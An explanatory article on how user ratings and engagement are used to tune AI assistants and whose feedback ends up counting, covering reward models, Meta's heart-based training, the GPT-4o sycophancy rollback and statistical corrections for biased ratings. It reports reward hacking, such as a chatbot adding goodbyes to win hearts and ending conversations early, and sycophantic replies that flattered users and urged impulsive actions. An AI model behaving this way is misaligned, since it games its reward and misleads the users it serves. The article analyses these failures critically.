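# Whose feedback counts when AI assistants are tuned on user satisfaction

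## How ratings and engagement shape an assistant

Developers keep changing AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini after release, partly in response to *user feedback*, which is anything users do that a developer reads as a judgement of an answer. Ratings and written comments, such as a thumbs-up or a reply saying the answer is wrong, are explicit feedback. Continuing the conversation, rephrasing the request or leaving counts as implicit feedback, though the user may have meant nothing by it. Developers also track *engagement*, which is how many people use a product, how often and for how long.

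Developers use ratings and engagement both to train assistants and to decide which version to release to the public. But users differ in how often they use an assistant, how much they know and how readily they rate, so tuning on their satisfaction could serve some better than others. Whether it does, and how developers should then weigh users against each other, depends first on how clicks are used in training.

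### From internet text to an assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text by processing trillions of fragments from the internet. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but this stage does not make it a helpful assistant.

Developers next train the network on examples of good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem of a failed update, describes a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. *Paid annotators*, whom a developer hires to compare or score answers, then look at a conversation with two possible replies and pick the better one. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of Meta's chatbots for social conversation, describes two forms of the job. Some annotators judge the last reply in a finished conversation,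 while others chat with the bot and choose between two replies at every turn.

No company can pay people to judge every answer, so it builds a *reward model*, a second network that learns from human judgements to predict how well people will judge an answer. The usual recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into scores. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at

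P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 in A's favor means that about 73% of judges would pick A, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. For each pair, training penalizes the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's actual choice, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. In Meta's version, the score depends on the standing instructions, the chatbot's character and the conversation so far, but not on who was judging. Where annotators disagree about similar replies, the network can therefore only learn a gap somewhere between those that would fit each annotator's choices.

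In the next step, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Preference tuning* is the general name for training an assistant to give answers that people, or a reward model standing in for them, rate higher. Developers usually combine several rewards, such as those for correctness and safety, and OpenAI notes that their relative weights shape the resulting behaviour.

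### What a heart or a thumbs-up adds

The Bradley-Terry formula compares two answers, so it does not fit a thumbs-up, which a user gives after seeing only one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta got around this for its Meta AI chatbot. Meta wanted to use ratings from users because annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and their choices may not match what ordinary users care about.

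Users of Meta AI could hold a finger on a reply to add a heart, and they did so for roughly one message in a thousand. The team collected a million examples, labelled each reply 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not, and oversampled the hearts until they made up a tenth of the set. The team then trained a classifier to estimate the probability of a heart from the conversation and the reply. Most zeros came from users who did nothing rather than users who had a complaint, so a reply that satisfied someone who never presses buttons was still labelled 0, which counted slightly against it.

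Hearts appeal to a company that wants people to come back partly because they are correlated with engagement. When hearts made up ten percentage points more of a new user's first-day signals, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%.

Han and colleagues then trained three assistants that differed only in how much the predicted hearts counted. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, the 0.1 version drew 9.7% more hearts than the version with no weight on hearts, and the 0.3 version drew 28% more. Their helpfulness scores, from a reward model trained on annotators' choices, were 4% and 16% lower, respectively. The replies became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

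The aggressive version also showed reward hacking, where training raises the score in ways that have little to do with quality. Users tend to leave a heart as they sign off, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and some of them ended conversations that the user had not finished.

### Choosing the version that ships

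User feedback also affects which model a developer releases. In an A/B test, a developer randomly assigns users to a new version or the current one and compares the two groups. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use in a small group of users. Meta's social chat team typically gave each version 10% of traffic and read the results after a week. These tests don't retrain the model, but a developer who keeps releasing the winner is still tuning on user feedback by choosing between whole models.

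The way a developer counts feedback can favour some users without anyone intending it. Han and colleagues counted hearts per prompt, so a person who sent fifty prompts during the test counted fifty times in the average. *Implicit weight* is the share of the training signal that comes from one user or group, whether or not anyone chose it. The averages used in release decisions weight users in a similar way.

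Nie and colleagues used two measures that weigh people differently. "Engagement breadth" is the share of periods in the week in which each user was active, averaged over users, so each user counts equally. "Engagement depth" is the average amount of use among those who used the product at all. Someone who stays away all week lowers breadth but is excluded from depth, and a few very heavy users can raise depth for the whole group.

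But developers can also set the weights explicitly. When the same team selected conversations for training, it capped each chatbot character at 3% of the data, regardless of popularity, and sampled across languages and regions to match either real traffic or a target the team had set.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model that then powered ChatGPT. Users soon complained of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them at the expense of honesty. Fortune described a user who said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and the assistant replied, "That's incredibly powerful. You're stepping into something very big". More seriously, OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April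 27, and on Monday began a full rollback that took about a day.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a revised version of the feature that remembers earlier conversations, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Even a small new reward that sometimes favours agreeable answers can increase sycophancy if it also dilutes the reward that penalizes them.

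It is less certain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were to blame. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the post-mortem reports no comparison run without the ratings signal. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the incident quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The ratings probably contributed, but we cannot tell from this incident whether they would have done the damage alone.

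OpenAI had run checks before launch, and they failed for different reasons. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, looked good, but none of those used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but this was hardly an independent check, because the test and the new reward both measured whether people liked the replies. A model that pleases people too much will do well on both. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reaction.

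In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. In a fuller post-mortem, it committed to adding sycophancy tests to the release process and to treating problems with personality, reliability or honesty as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testers more say and planned an optional "alpha" phase for users who want to comment before release.

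Nearly all of this concerns what OpenAI measures, not whose judgement it collects. OpenAI comes closer to the second question in its first statement, where it concedes that a single default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users and mentions an interest in "broader, democratic feedback". The alpha phase could even make the feedback less representative, since people who volunteer to test an unreleased model are unlikely to resemble users who never rate anything.

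### Meta's social chat models

The stated goal of Meta's CharacterFlywheel project was engagement. It produced the models behind the AI characters that users create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions, developed from Meta's open model Llama 3.1 between January 2024 and April 2025. The main reward came from annotators' comparisons. The team also trained classifiers to predict whether a user would follow a reply by writing again within ten minutes, pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down, adding a heart, or leaving a written comment.

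It worked by the team's own measures. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 raised both breadth and depth of engagement over the version they were tested against, by as much as 8.8% and 19.4% respectively. Other things improved too, such as how closely the bots stuck to the characters users had written for them, and the team fixed faults such as bots answering Hindi speakers in English. These results do not show whether users were better off. People may talk longer to a chatbot because they enjoy it or because they find it hard to stop, and a count of messages does not show which.

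Version 12 was the exception. Before each release, the team computed a "win rate", the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the new version's reply above the old one's. Successful versions had win rates between 50% and 65% on prompts from real users. Version 12 reached 70.7%, which looked like a large improvement, but its win rate on internal test conversations fell to 43.7%. After its release to real users, breadth changed by a negligible 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

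Nie and colleagues blame overfitting: training had pushed the assistant towards replies that the reward model had rarely seen and could not score reliably. Since then they have treated a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two rates, as a warning. The episode is sometimes awkward evidence against using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the main reward in version 12 came from annotators. But it does show that people can use an assistant less even when its predicted rating is high.

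The team objects to user signals for several reasons. Users often leave early clarifying questions unrated and give the thumbs-up to the concrete answer at the end, so the classifier came to favour long answers over questions. They also rate at the end of a conversation, while saying thanks and good night, which rewards flattery. The balance of positive and negative ratings differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier can predict ratings well by recognizing the type of conversation, regardless of the reply's quality. It can also base its prediction on the mood of the user's earlier messages instead of the latest answer.

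The bias against clarifying questions matters most for who gains. Someone new to a subject often can't state a request precisely the first time, as an expert usually can, and a model that has stopped asking what they mean will answer the wrong question at length. Nie and colleagues did not measure this effect by type of user, so it is only a plausible consequence.

They concluded that user-signal classifiers are unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, but kept two, for continuation and thumbs-up, to help with *rejection sampling*. In rejection sampling, existing models write several replies to a real prompt, the replies are ranked by score, and the best one joins the next round of training examples if it clears a threshold. The classifier can only choose among replies already written, whereas under reinforcement learning the assistant can gradually learn to produce replies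 that the classifier wrongly scores highly. Han and colleagues, also at Meta, had been willing to train directly on predicted hearts, with other rewards as a counterweight, so the question was unsettled even within one company.

### Why developers still want user feedback

Despite these problems, developers still use feedback from users rather than relying only on annotators and automated judges, partly for commercial reasons. Platformer reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that OpenAI aimed to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That December, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) described a chief executive who put ChatGPT's mass popularity ahead of more speculative projects. A company with such goals will want to know what keeps people coming back.

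A better reason is that users know things about an answer that nobody else does. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested this by planting errors in strong answers to 500 hard technical questions. A model corrupted each answer in four ways, for instance by deleting a crucial detail or reversing a logical condition. Another model then tried to improve the corrupted answer, either unaided or with simulated feedback explaining what to fix. A large model repaired 86.3% of the errors unaided and 95.6% with feedback. On 1,000 complaints from real conversations, feedback raised its success rate from 70% to 89%, and a small model's from 26% to 53%.

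A strong AI judge then compared pairs of revisions. In some pairs, only the revision that used feedback had solved the problem, so the right choice was clear. Among such pairs from the large model's revisions of real conversations, the judge picked the right one just 34% of the time. It often preferred a revision that polished the style but left the error in place. A developer who replaced users with AI judges would thus lose some of the corrections that the AI could not have made by itself.

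The figures from real conversations are rough because human and automated judgments of whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. The experiment also revised single answers rather than training an assistant, though the paper predicts that the result will carry over.

The type of feedback also made a large difference. A full explanation of the fix raised the repair rate by about 9 percentage points for the large model and 32 for the small one. A bare statement that something was wrong, which is about all a thumbs-down conveys, raised it by 3 and 10. Knowledgeable users therefore have an influence that counting ratings would not reveal. A user who can name the error provides more to learn from than one who only senses that something is wrong, while a user who doesn't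 notice the error provides no correction and may give a thumbs-up.

### Novices, marginalized users and vulnerable users

Discussions of who loses out often group together people with different problems. A *novice* knows little about the subject, the assistant, or both. A *marginalized user* belongs to a socially disadvantaged group, for instance because of language, dialect, income or country. A *vulnerable user* is easily harmed or misled by an answer at the time they receive it, whatever their knowledge or social group.

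Ratings can fail novice, marginalized and vulnerable users in different ways, and a person can belong to one of these groups without belonging to the others. A well-paid surgeon who asks how to prune a pear tree is a novice and may not notice a bad answer, but she is not disadvantaged, and a mediocre answer poses no danger to her. A database engineer in Dhaka who writes in Bengali about a system she has run for ten years is neither a novice nor in a vulnerable state of mind, but she may be marginalized by her language and country. She may notice a bad answer but have too few people like her among the raters. A finance professor who asks, in the week after his wife's death, whether to sell the house at once knows the subject thoroughly and has every social advantage, but he is vulnerable and may give a thumbs-up to the answer that hurts him.

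### Two arguments

The worry that tuning on satisfaction favours some users takes two forms. The first argument is about who gets counted:

1. The users whose feedback reaches training are not a fair sample of all users.
2. Groups of users want or need different answers.
3. Training on pooled feedback favours the groups that supply most of it.
4. The assistant does not make up the difference by adapting to each user.

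So assistants serve frequent, knowledgeable users better than the rest.

The argument needs all four premises. If everyone wanted the same answers, a lopsided sample would do little harm, because corrections from the experts who catch mistakes would help everyone. To some extent they do. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real complaints, the model classified 47.9% of them as ones that should apply to anyone asking the same question. Many of the others reflected taste or circumstance, as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and later added that it should be vegan. The fourth premise is also open to challenge, because assistants can now remember past conversations and follow a user's standing instructions.

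The conclusion also links frequent use with knowledge, but the users who supply more feedback are not always the knowledgeable ones. The hearts in Meta's data clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, where expertise matters little. The conclusion also wouldn't be established by finding a *quality gap*, a difference in the accuracy, completeness or usefulness of the answers different users get to the same request. Such a gap could come from pretraining rather than ratings, if the internet holds less text in a user's language.

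The second argument is that some users reward answers that harm them, which would be a problem even if every user rated every answer. Training then gives these users more such answers. Counting their ratings more heavily, the obvious remedy for the first problem, would make this one worse.

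## Whose ratings reach the developer

The first argument starts from the premise that the users whose feedback reaches training are not a fair sample of all users. The number of ratings that a user contributes to training is the product of three quantities:

messages sent × chance of rating a message × chance that the developer keeps the rating

A user's implicit weight is that user's product divided by the sum of all users' products. Because the quantities multiply, moderate differences in each can produce a very large difference in weight.

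Take an invented assistant with a hundred users, whose developer keeps every rating:

| | Daily users | Occasional users |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 80 |
| Messages per person per month | 300 | 20 |
| Messages in total | 6,000 | 1,600 |
| Chance of rating a message | 1% | 0.25% |
| Ratings | 60 | 4 |
| Share of people | 20% | 80% |
| Share of ratings | 94% | 6% |

A daily user contributes three ratings a month, while an occasional user contributes one every twenty months. Most of the imbalance comes from the number of messages. If both groups rated the same percentage of their messages, daily users would still supply 79% of the ratings, because they send 79% of the messages. For a daily user and an occasional user to contribute equally, the daily user would have to be one-fifteenth as likely to rate a message.

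The premise is close to certain for frequent users. It is less obvious that they also rate more readily, that they know more, or that marginalized users rate less. Those claims need evidence about who submits ratings.

### Who presses the buttons

In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, about six months after it launched. They recruited through their own social media accounts, forums for developers and ChatGPT enthusiasts, and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. At the time, users could press thumbs-up or thumbs-down and then add a written comment. They could also ask for a second answer and mark it as better, worse or the same.

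Of the respondents, 76% had given a thumbs rating at some point, 63% had compared a second answer with the first, and 29% had left a written comment. These shares are probably far too high for ChatGPT users in general, because the Prolific screening questions asked whether people had submitted feedback. Among those who had used the thumbs, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. Meta's logs showed about one heart per thousand messages. Remembered visits and logged messages are different units, but the gap suggests that the respondents were unusually keen raters.

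Within the sample, daily users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs rating, but the association was weak. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.166. Cooper and Zafiroglu tested 40 relationships, and this one was only just statistically significant after they corrected for that number.

The survey question was whether a person had *ever* given a rating, and someone who uses ChatGPT every day has had many more occasions to do so. Daily users would be more likely to have given one even if they rated the same percentage of their messages as occasional users. So the survey supports the idea that frequent users supply more ratings, but not the fourfold difference in rating rates in the invented example.

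The link with knowledge is weaker still. Respondents with training in AI, a job in AI or earlier experience of AI tools were not detectably more likely to have pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. People who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were, however, more likely to leave a written comment (V = 0.154), and people with training in AI may have been too, though that result narrowly missed significance. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that explaining an error helps a model far more than just complaining about it, so any extra influence knowledgeable users have probably comes more from what they write than from how often they press a button.

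But Cooper and Zafiroglu asked about knowledge of AI, not knowledge of the subject at hand. A nurse who has used no AI tool besides ChatGPT counts as inexperienced in their survey, even though she is an expert when she asks it about dressing a wound.

Thumbs ratings showed no significant association with age, gender or region. Region had a moderate association with written comments (V = 0.192), the only demographic association with any kind of feedback that remained significant after the correction.

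These null results are not very reassuring about marginalized users. More than three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and only 12 were 55 or older. Nine lived in Asia and nine in South America. Everyone recruited through Prolific had reported being fluent in English, and no published test compares respondents by language or income. A survey with this sample could easily miss a large gap. There is a hint of one in the answers to another question, where 23% of respondents reported a barrier to using ChatGPT or giving feedback, most often language or a poor internet connection.

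Cooper and Zafiroglu call their findings exploratory and warn that the sample does not represent ChatGPT users or the subset who give feedback. The answers are self-reported, and the respondents were early adopters, at a time when about 15% of American adults had tried ChatGPT. They also note that there is no freely available data on how many people submit feedback through ChatGPT or who they are, though OpenAI could presumably count them from its own logs.

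In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) analysed more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. They caution that because these users chose to give a rating, the data differ from ordinary traffic and may overrepresent problematic conversations.

The mix of raters can also change over time. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people press thumbs-down over them, so other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of vulnerability became more common in rated conversations. They could not tell whether users were in more distress, were more willing to talk about it, or whether vulnerable people were giving a larger share of the ratings. If the last explanation is right, vulnerable users could be gaining influence, whereas the first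 argument concerns groups that have too little.

The team used rated conversations partly because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones. Giving a conversation a thumbs up or down therefore also makes it more likely to be available to researchers later.

### When the opinion decides whether there is a rating

Recommender systems in online shops and streaming services had this problem long before AI assistants did. These systems learn from ratings of songs, films or products, and most people rate only a tiny fraction of the items available.

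Whether missing ratings bias an analysis depends on why they are missing. Ratings are *missing completely at random* if the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the ratings, as when a server loses every tenth one. They are *missing at random* if the chance depends only on things the analyst has observed. They are *missing not at random* if it depends on the missing opinion itself, for instance because people don't bother to rate songs that bore them. In this case, an analysis of the available ratings will usually be biased, and collecting more ratings in the same way won't remove the bias.

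In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) report 2006 survey data from 5,400 listeners to Yahoo's internet radio service. About 94% said they "very often" rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. Nearly 65% agreed that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

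The team then had the same listeners rate ten songs drawn at random. High ratings were many times rarer than among the songs listeners had chosen to rate. Some of that difference arises because the service played people music they were likely to enjoy, so they seldom heard songs they would have hated. Still, anyone who judged by the ordinary ratings alone would have thought listeners liked the catalogue much more than they did.

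Both kinds of gap can occur with an assistant. In the invented example, the developer knows how often each person writes, so it can observe and correct the difference between daily and occasional users. If occasional users rate an answer only when it delights them, the gap depends on their opinion of the answer, and the developer can't detect it from records of how often they write.

### Giving rare ratings more weight

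The standard correction gives more weight to ratings that had little chance of appearing. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, adapted it from medical statistics, where researchers face a similar problem when doctors choose which patients get a drug. Suppose a system predicts how every user would rate every film, and its owner wants to know the average error. With N pairs of users and films, the estimate is

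average error ≈ (1/N) × sum over the observed ratings of (error / P)

where P, the *propensity*, is the chance of observing that particular rating. A rating with a 1 in 20 chance of appearing counts twenty times, so it stands in for the nineteen similar ones that did not appear. On average, over many repetitions, the estimate is correct. The method is called *inverse propensity weighting*.

Schnabel and colleagues used a computer to fill in the missing ratings in a real set of film ratings, so that they knew every "true" rating. They then revealed about 5% of the ratings, favouring well-liked films, and compared two flawed sets of predictions. The first predicted five stars, the top rating, for many films that users would have given one star. The second predicted five stars for the same number of four-star films, a much less serious mistake. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars,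 respectively.

A plain average over the revealed ratings put the errors of the two sets of predictions at 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse set look far better. Users had rated very few of the films they hated, so mistakes on those films barely affected the average. The weighted estimate recovered the true errors, 0.102 and 0.026. A developer who relies on voluntary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could make a similar mistake when choosing between two versions of an assistant, if the people poorly served by one version seldom rate it.

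The correction also improved predictions on real data. Training with weights cut the average squared error from 1.89 to 0.99 on the Yahoo songs, and from 1.20 to 1.09 in an experiment in which 290 people shopped for coats.

To get the weights for the songs, Schnabel and colleagues used a small sample of the ratings Yahoo had collected on randomly chosen songs. For the coats, they estimated propensities from facts about the shoppers and products, such as a shopper's age and whether the shop had promoted the coat. *The Deconfounded Recommender* (2018) proposes an alternative that needs only the observed ratings.

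Propensities are harder to estimate for an assistant than for a film library. Thousands of people rate the same film, but hardly any two people get the same answer from an assistant, so a developer must base the estimates on broader features of the user, the request and the reply. The developer could also get closer to a random sample by choosing at random whom to ask for feedback. By May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes showed people two answers and asked which they preferred. People can ignore such a request, but they don't have to think of giving feedback themselves.

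Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, extend this line of work to reward models trained on clicks, copies and skips. They point out that some responses are more likely to get feedback than others, and that a response without feedback isn't necessarily bad. Their method corrects for both problems by sorting the training examples into four hidden groups, and it improved the assistants they trained. The bias they describe comes from differences between responses, so a developer worried about who is rating would also have to model differences between people.

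### What the correction costs

In the invented example, a daily user is expected to contribute 3 ratings a month and an occasional user 0.05, so the inverse weights are 1/3 and 20. The 60 ratings from daily users then count for 20 in total and the 4 from occasional users count for 80, which matches the balance of the two groups in the population.

But four ratings now carry 80% of the weight. If one occasional user pressed the wrong thumb, that slip would count as much as everything the daily users said in the whole month. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted ratings that would give an equally precise average:

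effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here it is 100² / (60 × 1/9 + 4 × 400), or about 6, so the developer's 64 ratings give only as much precision as about 6 would. Schnabel and colleagues acknowledge this loss of precision in general terms and suggest that overestimating very small propensities can be worthwhile, because it limits the largest weights, though it adds some bias. The table shows the effect of several choices in the example.

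| Weighting | Daily users' share of the weight | Effective number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 64 |
| Every message counts equally | 79% | 47 |
| Every person counts equally, but no weight above 5 | 50% | 15 |
| Every person counts equally | 20% | 6 |

Correcting only for differences in how likely people are to rate a message loses fairly little statistical precision. Most of the loss comes from also counting each person equally, however much they use the assistant. That loss can be calculated, but whether a person who writes fifteen times as much should count for more is not a statistical question.

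A large company has far more than 64 ratings, so it could lose nine tenths of its precision and still answer questions about its users as a whole. But it would again have too few ratings for a small group, such as occasional users who write in Bengali about their taxes.

Weighting also cannot recover the opinions of people who never rate. Schnabel and colleagues assume that every rating has some chance of appearing. Their formula divides by that chance, the propensity, so it fails when the propensity is zero. In a typical month, about 76 of the 80 occasional users rate nothing. The weight of 20 is fair if they are just like the four who do. But if the four are unusual, say because only they are confident enough to judge an answer, the weighting treats their ratings as representative of all occasional users. The corrected data will have the right proportions of daily and occasional users either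 way, so the developer may not notice.

### Silence and politeness

Developers can infer feedback from users who never rate a response by interpreting what they do next. This includes more users, but someone has to decide what it means when a user doesn't reply.

Meta's hearts classifier treated a reply without a heart as a mild negative. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes a classifier whose labelling guide scored moving straight on to the next request as a mild success, though in practice the classifier mostly labelled it unclear. Under the guide for a later version, the classifier was to learn nothing from a user moving on. Users who give no feedback at all have various reasons. When Cooper and Zafiroglu asked the 78 respondents who had given none why, 27 had not known about the buttons, 21 lacked the time or interest, and 17 were satisfied and saw no need. Only one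 was dissatisfied and thought feedback would change nothing, but a survey of current users misses people who had already given up on ChatGPT.

A polite reply can be more misleading than no reply. Kongsilp ran a simulation, published in November 2026, in which a very small language model shopped for simulated customers in an online store. The customers reacted as people do, with complaints, clear thanks, vague replies and polite ways of giving up. Each night, a separate classifier read these reactions, and the model trained on the attempts that the classifier classified as successes.

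One customer wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model bought nothing, and the customer left saying "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The classifier gave this its top score, with 92% confidence, so the failed attempt became a training example.

Three of the five runs collapsed after learning from between one and three such farewells on the first night. Their scores fell to between 0 and 3 out of 100 on a test where the untrained model scored about 13, and they never recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57, close to the average of 62 for models trained on the true outcomes. In this store, collapse mostly meant the model stopped buying anything, which the polite customers had seemed to approve of.

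A larger classifier may not solve the problem. Kongsilp had a much bigger model write practice reactions and then label them, and it misclassified half of its own politely unhappy messages as approval.

After the collapses, he built a new classifier that first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for success, down from 15.8%. But it also recognized fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%.

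Four of the five runs with the new classifier did well for two weeks and then declined, even though few of their lessons were wrong. They learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about twenty for the models given the true outcomes. Kongsilp does not know whether the small number of attempts caused the decline.

In a second test, the simulated customers could not see whether the assistant had really changed their bookings and orders. They thanked the assistant sincerely, and the classifier interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations the classifier accepted were failures. Interpreting the customers' words better could not have revealed these failures, because the customers did not know about them.

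These collapses exaggerate what would happen to a commercial assistant. A single wrong lesson could dominate a night's training here, whereas a company trains on vastly more data. All the customers were also simulated, and Kongsilp designed the shoppers himself. He built the improved classifier after seeing the first one fail, and its instructions included a nearly identical farewell as a worked example, so its low error rate comes from a test that favored it.

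Even so, more data will not remove an error that is always in the same direction. If people in one group tend to soften their complaints, a developer who mistakes politeness for satisfaction will record the assistant's failures as successes, and the group will look better served than it is. Kongsilp did not compare groups, so the size of any such effect is unknown. A developer could easily miss it, because the group could supply plenty of feedback and be weighted correctly.

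### What the developer keeps

After users react to an assistant, its developer decides which conversations to train on. Nie and colleagues describe this step in unusual detail for Meta's social chatbots. Even the paid annotators whose judgments inform the main reward see only the conversations they are given, so a user whose conversations Meta discards has no influence at this stage.

The team first filtered for safety and privacy, then removed requests that closely resembled others. Removing these near-duplicates probably gives less weight to people who repeatedly ask for the same thing. Next, the team adjusted the sample by language and region. Adjusting it to match the original traffic preserves any imbalance in that traffic, while adjusting it to meet a set target lets the team decide who should count.

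Some of the constraints favour newcomers. At least 10% of the sample had to come from the first turn of a conversation, because first impressions affect whether people stay. The team also balanced short and long conversations, which it said was to serve both new users and "power user retention". So the weight given to heavy users was partly deliberate.

The team also favored conversations with high "prompt quality", meaning that the model understood and answered the request well, because these give a clearer training signal. This could exclude more conversations from novices, who don't know the right words and so more often write requests that the model misunderstands. But the team also selected difficult requests, which could bring some of those conversations back. Nie and colleagues do not report which users ended up with more or less representation.

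The team reports one accident in choosing difficult requests for reinforcement learning. It used a common shortcut, picking the requests on which the model's replies got the lowest average reward. Long conversations tended to score lower whatever their quality, so this rule made role-play and romantic conversations four times as common as they should have been. The team then switched to requests on which the scores of different replies varied most. Without that change, people who use chatbots for romance would have had much more influence on the model.

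Meta's list of constraints includes a cap per chatbot character but no cap per user. In the invented example, keeping at most one rating per person per month would leave about 19 ratings from daily users and 4 from occasional ones. The daily users' share of ratings would fall from 94% to 83%, and most occasional users would still be unrepresented.

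## Whether different users want different answers

In the invented assistant, occasional users made up 80% of the people but supplied only 6% of the ratings. That distorts the developer's picture only if they would have judged the answers differently. The error in the developer's estimate of average satisfaction is

error = (occasional users' share of people − their share of ratings) × (daily users' average − occasional users' average)

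Suppose daily users like 80% of answers and occasional users like 60%. The ratings then suggest 79% satisfaction when the true figure is 64%.

A developer choosing between two answers can still choose correctly when some groups of users are much less satisfied than others. If occasional users are harder to please but prefer the same answer as daily users, the people who rate most will still pick the answer both groups prefer. So the second premise requires groups to prefer different answers, which is harder to show than a difference in average scores.

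### Taste, values and need

Suppose two tenants ask an assistant how to get a deposit back from a landlord. They differ in *taste* if one likes numbered steps and the other likes a friendly paragraph. They differ in *values* if one thinks it is fair to threaten legal action at once and the other finds that aggressive. They differ in *need*, meaning what an answer must explain before they can use it, if one has been to a small claims court and the other has never heard of it.

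When an answer doesn't suit a user's taste, the harm is usually small, and the user can ask for another format. When two users' values conflict, there may be no answer that both accept. A correct answer can be useless to a user if it doesn't meet their needs, and they may not know what to ask for. The worry about novices is mostly about needs, but most of the research is about values.

*Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on users' tastes. The researchers collected 1,206 sessions in which Americans chatted with one of six assistants and then discussed the experience with an AI interviewer. Some DeepSeek-R1 users enjoyed seeing the reasoning it displays before it answers, but others wanted to be able to turn the display off. Many participants, whichever assistant they had used, complained that it was too wordy.

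### Disagreement about values

An early and much-cited study compared the opinions of models with those of the public. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. For each question, they measured how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the group's:

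alignment = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

If everyone in a group picks the first of four options and the model always picks the third, the distance is 2 and the alignment is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. Davinci, an OpenAI model trained only on internet text, averaged 0.77 with both very conservative and very liberal Americans. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, matched both groups less well, averaging 0.66 with the conservatives and 0.71 with the liberals. One reason is that it tended to give the same answer to a question almost every time, whereas people within each group disagree. For example, it expressed approval of President Biden more than 99% of the time.

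Those models are now outdated, and the study didn't collect ratings of answers. A conservative who wants help with a spreadsheet may not care what the assistant would say about gun laws. If she does ask about gun laws, she may prefer a neutral summary to an answer that agrees with her.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who chatted with 21 models in late 2023. Each participant wrote an opening message, received replies of at most about 50 words from up to four models, and scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers asked each participant for two conversations about anything, two about the participant's values and two about something controversial.

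The models' ranking depended on who was rating. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. But random samples of 100 participants also produced very different orders among the top ten, so some of the regional shifts may be due to chance. People from different backgrounds also tended to raise different topics, and a model can do well on one topic and badly on another.

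In the American sample, the most popular model was a participant's first choice among four only 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone. They may be right, but the figure could also fall below half if everyone had the same preferences and different models did best on different questions.

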